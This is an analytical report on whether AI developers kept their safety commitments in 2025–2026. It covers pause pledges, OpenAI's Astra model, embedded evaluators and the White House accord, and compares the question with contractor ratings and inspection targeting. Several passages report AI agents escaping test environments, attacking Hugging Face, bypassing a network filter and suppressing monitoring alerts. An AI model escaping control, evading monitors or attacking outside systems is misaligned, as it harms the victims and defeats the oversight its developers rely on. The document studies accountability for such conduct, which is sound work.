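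Kaplan's reason, competition, probably explains more of the decision. Even in Karnofsky's account, a slowdown would have been damaging mainly because other companies would have kept building. Competition is also the more worrying reason for anyone relying on Anthropic's other promises, because it would make any promise that slows the company down harder to keep. Gallagher, who criticizes the decision, agrees that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

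Even after the changes in version 3.0, Anthropic's framework received the highest grade of the nine companies in the institute's 2026 index, a B−, and reviewers credited it with outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Recording the change only as "weakened" would leave out those provisions.

The other three companies also loosened their commitments. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has retreated from its own. Anthropic's retreat, which one reviewer blamed for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

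As far as is publicly known, none of the four pledges had required a pause before the company weakened it. Weakening them therefore counts as withdrawal, and nobody can say whether the companies would have kept the original pledges.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute notes that all three positions depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three companies offered to pause first, and they left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

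A conditional promise can still be worth having. Arms treaties seldom require one country to disarm alone, and a government doesn't lose respect for insisting that its rival disarm too. But those treaties specify what each country must do and when. If a developer pledges to pause only if all the others do, and nobody has defined a pause, it can hardly break the pledge, and keeping it adds little to the developer's record.

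### Anthropic's stricter safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy committed it to stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, Anthropic had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but could not rule it out. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards, which included filters to block dangerous questions about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

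Anthropic called the step precautionary, but it had already committed to something like it. Under its policy, a model counted as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Keeping that commitment took money and staff time, and filters of this kind sometimes block harmless questions and annoy customers. Anthropic still released the model, so the commitment was much easier to keep than a pause would have been.

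About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to cover less of the risk of theft by its own staff. A fair record would show that Anthropic kept the promise as worded that day and that it had made the wording easier to meet shortly before.

The institute also reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance within the United States. Anthropic had set those limits before the dispute, but they were narrower than its original position. The institute lists it among four companies that gave up earlier bans on military use. Limits on how customers use a model are also difficult to verify. When interviewers pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about its possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not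 know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Critics soon asked whether OpenAI had already broken a promise by developing the models. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean…* (2026), that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before development can continue on a model rated Critical for cybersecurity, and that the model appeared to qualify. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought so too. Both groups regularly criticise the industry, and Encode's founder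 is one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, so these organisations' judgements are not fully independent of one another.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model, Astra. It paused work on the model, moved it into isolated testing and committed to an outside evaluation, according to *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026). This is some of the better evidence in OpenAI's favour, because its framework called for safeguards at that level and the company interrupted work on its next flagship product to put them in place.

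The date the obligation began remains in doubt. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on 21 July, 17 days earlier. If the models behind the attack already met the Critical definition, the obligation began in July or before. OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached a threshold, so Karnofsky's worry about pressure applies here too, although OpenAI did make the unwelcome announcement in August.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later without its most advanced cyber abilities (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). The framework required adequate safeguards but let OpenAI choose them, so OpenAI had already committed to some restriction, but not to this specific one.

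There are also reasons to think OpenAI would have restricted the model anyway. Anthropic reserved its own Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations on the same day that OpenAI announced Astra's rating. In June the US Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute. With the government willing to intervene, even a company that did not care about its own framework might have withheld the dangerous abilities. OpenAI also did not give up the whole market, as it had opened GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers by November, The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports.

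OpenAI paused training twice. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped some of the training that prepares its newest models for release for two weeks in August, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader halt for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed that decision to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

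The August pause at least partly fits the framework's requirement for safeguards at the Critical level. No published threshold seems to have required the September pause. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so outsiders cannot check whether it resumed too early. The two pauses also do not fully fit the account of weakened pledges, because OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its competitors. However, it did so after its models had caused serious trouble, and a pledge to pause is supposed to take effect before that.

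On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) calls this a delay and says the company was weighing the model's improved abilities against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI executive Tom Duff Gordon later told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had made too little progress on alignment. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that the company had scrapped the release.

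Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The decision fits that rule, but OpenAI sets the acceptable level itself and did not publicly tie this case to any threshold. The decision appears to have been a sacrifice, since it put the whole product at stake and not just its cyber abilities. But OpenAI also had a great deal to lose by going ahead. California was already investigating the company and served it with a subpoena the next day. Duff Gordon offered the decision to MPs as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is some evidence of that, but weaker evidence that OpenAI keeps its commitments when it is not under outside scrutiny.

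David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. After resigning, he wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it moved from one launch to the next, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In the reported remarks, Robinson criticizes the company's culture but does not identify a particular promise that it broke.

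In its lawsuit of 16 November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The department also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and says the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

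In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major developer had found. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models hacked outside organisations during tests, which supports his point about the problem. But the court would have to decide whether OpenAI's assurances about its own testing were true, and the other companies' disclosures don't settle that.

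California's Attorney General cites OpenAI's own October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Similarly, among companies that missed their climate targets, the few that suffered for it had admitted the failure. By mid-November no court had tested any of California's allegations.

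### Table of cases

These cases attracted attention, so the proportions are not a compliance rate. "Required" means that a commitment already in force called for the conduct.

| Date | Developer | Commitment | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | OpenAI | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 for alignment research, over four years | Team disbanded within a year; insiders say it never got the share | Reportedly broken; no published figures |
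| Mar 2025 | Google | Report on significant new models | First report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks late | Kept late; Google called the release experimental |
| Feb–Aug 2025 | xAI | Safety framework by February, then by 10 May | Published on 20 August | Kept six months late |
| Feb 2025 onwards | Mistral, Z.ai | Safety framework by February 2025 | None published by June 2026 | Broken |
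| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stricter safeguards if it could not rule out a weapons threshold | Switched them on for Claude Opus 4, after narrowing the security standard | Kept; required |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | No release at a dishonesty rate of 50% or more | Released Grok Code Fast 1 at 71.9% | Broken as worded; xAI says the limit did not apply |
| Around Jan 2026 | Anthropic | None to make its voluntary policy binding | Wrote a thinner framework for SB 53 | Not a breach |
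| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards at a "High" cyber rating, as critics read it | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without clearly meeting the standard | Disputed |
| Feb 2026 | Google | New evaluations after a large gain in performance | Says it ran additional ones for Deep Think | Unknown |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Removed the pledge | Withdrawn |
| By mid-2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Pause pledges | Weakened or voided them | Weakened or withdrawn |
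| Jun–Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Assess four kinds of risk and publish details | No tiers for three releases | Alleged breach; OpenAI denies it |
| Jul–Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Safeguards before further development of a Critical model | Paused work on Astra on 7 August | Required and kept from August; critics say it applied earlier |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | The same | Paused some training for two weeks | Partly required |
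| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Adequate safeguards for a Critical model | Released Astra without its most advanced cyber abilities | Kept; safeguards required, but not this one |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | No known commitment | Halted training of its most capable models | Apparently not required |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept; OpenAI sets the acceptable level |
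| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Assurances of strict control over testing | California sued over escaped agents | Alleged; untested in court |

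## Whether AI developers' earlier records foretold their later conduct

Developers that disclosed more about their White House commitments in 2024 generally got better safety grades in 2026, which is some evidence that a record predicts later conduct. But few companies appear in both sets of scores, and the scores depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. The correlations and probabilities below are this reference's own calculations from the researchers' published figures.

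### Early scores and later grades

Wang and colleagues used evidence up to December 2024. Stelling and colleagues published their scores for safety frameworks a year later, and the Future of Life Institute graded companies on evidence up to June 2026. Eight companies appear in the first two assessments, and four of those appear in all three.

| Company | White House commitments, 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
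|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 8% | Not graded |

A rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is exactly reversed. When no companies tie, the formula is

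1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Between the White House scores and the Index, OpenAI and Anthropic swap places while Google and Meta stay third and fourth. Σd² is therefore 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A correlation this high would occur by chance one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders for four companies give a correlation of 0.8 or more.

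The framework scores allow a larger test, with eight companies. Their rank correlation with the White House scores is 0.86 (tied companies share the average of their ranks), and only about one random ordering in 200 would give a correlation at least that high. Much of this result comes from Nvidia and Cohere, which are at the bottom of both lists. Without them the correlation falls to 0.66, which about 9% of random orderings would match or exceed. The other six companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the early scores separated Forum members from the two outsiders better than they ranked the members.

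Even the stronger result has little to do with conduct, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised in their frameworks. A company with a large policy staff can write detailed accounts of its past and detailed plans for its future. The researchers acknowledge that they may overrate a company that promises a lot and does not follow through.

The Index's "Current Harms" grades come closer to measuring results. They cover how models perform on safety tests, how well companies protect users' privacy, and how companies respond to serious incidents. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, and Meta got a D−. The correlation between these grades and the White House scores is 0.63, and a quarter of random orderings would give a correlation at least that high.

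The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework provides a small test of compliance itself. Stelling and colleagues list twelve companies that published one and six that had not. Nine of these eighteen had also signed the White House commitments, and all but Inflection published a framework. Inflection also had the lowest White House score of the nine, at 36.7%. This is the result we would expect if past records predict compliance, although a random guess would have picked Inflection one time in nine. Writing a framework is also far easier than delaying a model, so the result mainly concerns easy promises.

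### How the Index changed in half a year

The Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from winter 2025, allows a comparison over a shorter period. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the top three in both editions. Meta rose from sixth place (grade D) to fourth (D+), and xAI fell from fourth (D) to seventh (F).

OpenAI's apparent fall from C+ to C may not be a real decline. Its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute lists OpenAI's grade as C in one place and C+ in another.

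For the eight companies in both editions, the correlation between the winter letter grades and the summer scores is 0.80. About 1% of random orderings would produce a correlation that high. But the institute kept 35 of its indicators and nearly all of its reviewers, so the two editions should agree somewhat even if the grades had little to do with conduct.

The agreement comes entirely from the gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other five (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek), the correlation is zero. Four of them had a D in winter, so the letter grades could barely rank them, but the one with a lower grade, Alibaba Cloud, was in the middle of the five by summer. Someone using the winter grades could have predicted the summer leaders, but not which of the other companies would improve.

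Meta rose because it published a more detailed framework and carried out more evaluations, both internal and external. The reviewers also noted that it had begun to engage with the risks of the most advanced models. xAI had answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but did not answer this one, and reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok model had made sexualised images of people, including minors. The summer edition added an indicator for serious incidents, so part of xAI's fall may come from the change in what the institute measured.

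### Promises that cost the most

The institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. None of the three sets of scores covers only commitments that required a company to give something up.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored well above the average of 53.3% on the White House commitments, and all four later weakened or withdrew their pledges to pause. Because the outcome was the same for all four, it can't be correlated with their scores. A forecaster who relied on the early scores would have had no reason to expect any of them to retreat.

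Meta's grade rose during the same period that reviewers found it had retreated from its pause pledge. The institute gave it credit for better risk analysis and more testing, which may well make its models safer. But the higher grade could have misled someone who wanted to know whether Meta would stop a profitable project.

The wording of the frameworks was probably a better warning than the scores. Stelling and colleagues noticed that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead them to lower their standards together. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described much the same thing happening to the pause pledges. The warning was partly an observation, since OpenAI had added its clause about competitors in April 2025. Still, a reader could have learned more about OpenAI's pledge from that clause than from the company's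 score of 83.3%.

### Repeated failures and reversals

xAI is the clearest case of one failure following another. It missed two deadlines for its safety framework, released Grok 4 without publishing safety results, and then broke the limit on dishonesty in the framework it finally published. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anyone who had lowered their forecast for xAI after the first missed deadline would have done well.

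These failures are partly connected, though. The missed deadlines concerned the same unfinished document, and a shortage of safety staff might alone explain all of the failures. In 2026, the institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If understaffing is the cause, xAI's record should predict its conduct until it hires such a team, and be much less useful after that.

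Anthropic, by contrast, had the second-highest score on the White House commitments. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out a dangerous ability. Nine months later it withdrew its pause pledge, a much more demanding promise.

OpenAI reportedly never gave its alignment team the computing power it had promised in 2023, but in August 2026 it paused work on Astra to put the required safeguards in place. Its later conduct was better than its earlier record, although the pause came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was under heavy pressure to be careful.

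Reversals like these do not refute the idea that records predict conduct. In the earlier example with two types of company, a company keeps its next costly promise with probability 0.75 after keeping one and 0.375 after breaking one, so more than a third of companies that break a costly promise still keep the next. Comparing two hypotheses gives a rough idea of how much these three cases should count. The first is that records predict as strongly as in that example, and the second is that records predict nothing and every company keeps costly promises with probability 0.60.

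xAI's second failure is 0.625/0.40, or 1.56, times as likely if records predict. Anthropic's withdrawal, counted here as a failure, has a ratio of 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, and OpenAI's improvement has a ratio of 0.375/0.60, also 0.625. Multiplying the three gives 0.61, so someone who began with even odds would end up 38% confident that records predict. If Anthropic's withdrawal does not count as a failure, since it broke no promise then in force, the figure is 49%.

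This calculation ignores disputed cases and treats every promise as equally hard to keep. A handful of cases can hardly show whether a developer's record predicts its later conduct, and a critic who cites only xAI or only Anthropic's withdrawal will be far too confident.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two sets of promises from September 2026 allow a fairer test, because observers can decide what would count as keeping them before knowing the outcome.

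On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase "employee-like access".

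Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received company computers, office space and internal tools like those of its own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

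This closely matches what Anthropic promised, but the promise probably suited Anthropic, which had been building a system of outside evaluators since 2025. METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Only METR has the highest level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

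A METR report of 5 November hints at how Anthropic may handle unwelcome findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward result for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted many of the conclusions but said that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", including exactly what was driving the acceleration. He also said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The report should therefore not count as follow-through. If Anthropic removes similar material from a report by the embedded team, though, METR will be free to say whether the removal was justified.

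OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

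The assessors do have access, but less than an employee has. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

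Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, but it can report that OpenAI refused to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out these terms and praises the choice of assessors, but says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

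Mowshowitz seems to be right about the programme as it stood in November. OpenAI had carried out part of Altman's pledge, which counts as selective implementation so far. It is too early to call it a breach, because Altman does not appear to have set a deadline and OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. If OpenAI later measures itself only against the accord, it will have replaced Altman's pledge with a less demanding commitment.

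### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

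The accord originally did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies do not have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A company could therefore hire an undemanding auditor, keep the findings secret and still claim to have complied.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for several of the promises, listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table shows what had happened by 4 December and includes suggested criteria for judging whether each promise has been kept. The deadline for embedded evaluators, a year after the pledges, is this reference's own choice.

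| Promise | Position on 4 December 2026 | What would count as kept | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Six METR staff have employee-level access | The access continues, and METR has published an assessment with removals only in the agreed categories | 12 September 2027 |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | Four organisations have narrower access | At least one outside team can use internal systems and speak to staff much as an employee could, and has published its findings | 12 September 2027 |
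| All six: internal team and external auditor | Not yet due; OpenAI says its assessors support this commitment | The company identifies the team and names an auditor it has hired | 31 December 2026 |
| All six: process for introducing internal controls | Not yet due | The company announces a process that covers models entering systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
| All six: minimum internal standards | Not yet due | The company publishes the standards, or its auditor confirms that they are in place | 31 January 2027 |
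| All six: board committee | Not yet due | An independent committee has met to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies agreed only to "aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January, so a meeting in February would be late but arguably not a breach. If a company says nothing about its auditor or standards, its status should be "unknown".

Keeping the accord's early promises would be weak evidence of reliability, because even a company that cared nothing for its promises would have good reason to meet these deadlines. Hiring an auditor costs these companies little, and the government is watching. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force that Trump set up on 4 October, has said that the government must make sure the commitments lead to action (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). His recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027,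 the day after the accord's last deadline. Congress is also considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Missing a deadline would be more informative. If past records predict conduct, xAI should be the most likely of the six to miss the December deadline, since it missed two deadlines for its safety framework and has the lowest Index score of the five developers that the institute graded. If only xAI missed it, the prediction would be correct, though a random guess would have had a one in six chance of being right.

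The embedded evaluators should provide stronger evidence, because a company that lets outsiders publish what they find could lose customers or investors. Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027 if they began when OpenAI signed. By then, observers should be able to see whether OpenAI has widened the assessors' access and how much it asked Apollo to remove from its reports. METR works at both companies, so it will also be able to compare how each responds when METR wants to publish something damaging.

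## How governments and buyers weigh a record

Governments and large buyers often have to act on a company's record before anyone has shown how well it predicts the company's future conduct. Purchasing officers compare bidders partly by how their earlier contracts went, prosecutors decide how much an old offence should count against a company, and safety inspectors use past records to choose which few workplaces to visit. Their rules set out which factors give past conduct more or less weight, and researchers have measured the effects of some of those rules.

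### How US agencies rate contractors

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *42.1502 Policy* (2026) requires American federal agencies to rate their larger contractors at least once a year and again when the work ends. Officials enter the ratings in CPARS, a government-wide database. A rating generally applies to the company or division that did the work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *42.1501 General* (2026), the record includes the quality of the work, cost control, punctuality, and whether the contractor was reasonable and cooperative.

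Agencies rate a contractor's performance on a scale from exceptional to unsatisfactory. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *42.1503 Procedures* (2026) directs them to collect views from technical staff, contract managers and, where appropriate, the people who use the product. The contractor then has 14 days to comment. If the contractor disagrees with the rating, someone senior to the contracting officer reviews the disagreement, but the agency makes the final decision.

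When the company next bids, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the agency to consider how recent and relevant the information is, where it came from, its context, and the general trend in the company's performance. A company that delivered three software projects six months, three months and then one month late has a poor average, but its performance is improving. If a flood closed its offices during the first project, that counts in its favor too.

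The regulation sets no fixed weights for these factors. The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, lets each agency judge how relevant a record is, provided the agency follows the criteria it announced, according to decisions collected in Wifcon's *FAR 15.305 (a)(2)(ii)*. Two agencies can therefore judge the same contractor differently without breaking the rules. Ratings generally expire three years after the contract ends, or six years for construction.

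Some of these details may soon change. An executive order of April 2025 began an overhaul to shorten the whole regulation. Agencies including the Office of Personnel Management and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, have approved new model text for the part on contractor ratings.

### How prosecutors treat earlier misconduct

Federal prosecutors follow much more specific guidance when deciding whether to charge a company. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* lists ten factors for judging a company's history of misconduct and explains which kinds of history should count most.

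| | More weight | Less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Recent US criminal cases | Criminal cases more than ten years old; civil or regulatory cases more than five years old |
| Similarity | Similar misconduct, or the same root cause | Unrelated misconduct |
| Seriousness | Widespread misconduct, especially if senior managers took part | Minor or isolated misconduct |
| People | The same staff or management | A related company with separate managers and compliance staff |
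| Ownership | The same company or a close relative | A business that the company bought later and has since reformed |

Prosecutors discount old or distant cases because they may reveal less about the company's present culture, controls and appetite for risk. This fits the evidence on alliances and Soviet arms control, where a change of leader or government often made the earlier record a poor guide. Prosecutors also use a rough base rate when they compare a company in a heavily regulated industry with its peers, since nearly all of them will have some regulatory cases against them.

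In March 2026 the US Department of Justice introduced a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust that is harsher on repeat offenders. A company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage can normally expect not to be prosecuted, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as earlier offences. Jones Day explains in *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026) that under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, an earlier case counted only if it was both similar and less than five years old. Under the new policy, meeting either condition is enough. Cleary Gottlieb, in *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), interprets the new wording as covering any criminal case from the past five years and any similar one, however old.

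Suppose a company settled a bribery case twelve years ago and now reports new bribery. The old case now counts as an aggravating circumstance, though it would not have in 2025. Under the older guidance, it would still generally get less weight because of its age. Reed Smith also notes that prosecutors may recommend against prosecution despite aggravating circumstances.

If prosecutors decide that a company's earlier case rules out declining to prosecute, the US Justice Department resolves the matter through a non-prosecution agreement. The agreement lasts less than three years, involves no outside monitor, and takes 50% to 75% off the lowest fine in the sentencing guidelines. Companies that qualify for neither treatment can get at most 50% off. A company's record therefore affects how severe the outcome is, but seldom determines it alone.

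Prosecutors want to punish offenders and deter others as well as forecast conduct, and under the department's guidance a company "is expected to learn from its mistakes". A fifteen-year-old offence might justify a heavier penalty for a new one even if it hardly improves a prediction. Anyone adapting the 2026 policy to forecast a developer's conduct should probably give old cases less weight than the policy does.

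### Choosing which sites to inspect

Inspectors can use firms' records to decide which firms to check. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, even though regulators rarely fined violators. In his model, the regulator divides firms into an ordinary group and a strict group. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group, where it faces more inspections and larger fines, and it can return to the ordinary group by passing inspections.

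An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Inspectors visit 10% of the ordinary group each year and 50% of the strict group. A violator caught in the ordinary group pays nothing but moves to the strict group, where the fine is 10. Firms weigh each year's costs at 90% of the previous year's. The average fine for violating in the strict group is only 5 a year, but a firm there will spend up to 16.8 a year on compliance if passing one inspection returns it to the ordinary group.

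After leaving the strict group, the firm violates again, so it complies only about a sixth of the time. If each pass gave it only a one-in-five chance of release, it would comply half the time, but only if compliance cost it less than 7.4 a year. A regulator that keeps violators in the strict group longer gets more years of compliance from each of them, but gives them less reason to earn release.

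A firm's clean record in the strict group is also poor evidence of how it will behave after it leaves, because it may have complied only to get out.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has to target its inspections because it is responsible for about eight million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which OSHA chose some sites at random, so they could compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

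They then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved by choosing sites differently. Inspecting the sites where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices did. Inspecting the sites with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. A regulator that can forecast injuries well may therefore not need to estimate which companies respond best to inspection, which is much harder.

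A good forecast needs the right amount of history. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) reports that in 2013 OSHA scheduled routine inspections using only each workplace's reported injury rate for the previous year. The figures from Johnson and colleagues imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical site in their study. If injuries happen independently, luck alone will often move a year's count up or down by two, so one unlucky year can make a site look dangerous.

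Averaging several years reduces the effect of luck but includes older years, when the site may have been safer or more dangerous. Suppose the underlying rate moves up or down at random by a typical amount *s* each year. For an average of *n* years, the expected squared error in forecasting next year's underlying rate is

5/n + s² × (n + 1)(2n + 1) / (6n).

The first term is luck, which shrinks as the window lengthens, and the second is change at the site, which grows. The square root gives the typical error:

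| Years averaged | Typical error if the site changes slowly (s = 0.5) | Typical error if it changes fast (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Eight years of history works best for the slow-changing site and two for the fast-changing one. Using only the last year is a mistake for both. AI developers are probably closer to the fast-changing site, since a developer can replace its leadership and most of its products within two or three years. But a developer may have only one or two hard-to-keep promises fall due in a year, so a two-year window could contain very few cases. Giving older cases less weight is a better compromise than excluding them after a fixed date.

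### What happened when a utility began scoring suppliers

*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies a company that changed its suppliers' conduct by scoring them. Acea supplies electricity and water to the Rome area and hires contractors to maintain its grid. In October 2007, after several deadly accidents, it began auditing the contractors' work sites against 136 safety and quality requirements. Its contracts already included penalties, but Acea had never enforced them because the Italian courts were slow.

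For about two months, Acea audited suppliers without telling them why, and they complied with about 25% of the requirements checked. In December Acea announced that it would use the results to award contracts, with price counting for 75% of a bid's score and a "reputation index" for the other 25%. Compliance rose to more than 80% before the first such auction, in 2010, and then settled at around 90%. Compliance with work-site safety requirements rose from 31% before the announcement to 96% in the final years of the study.

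The index was a weighted average of the previous 12 months' audits, with more important requirements counting up to five times as much as the least important. Acea chose the sites and the three-person audit teams at random to make bribery and favouritism harder. Over ten years its auditors gave 302,634 scores to 73 contractors.

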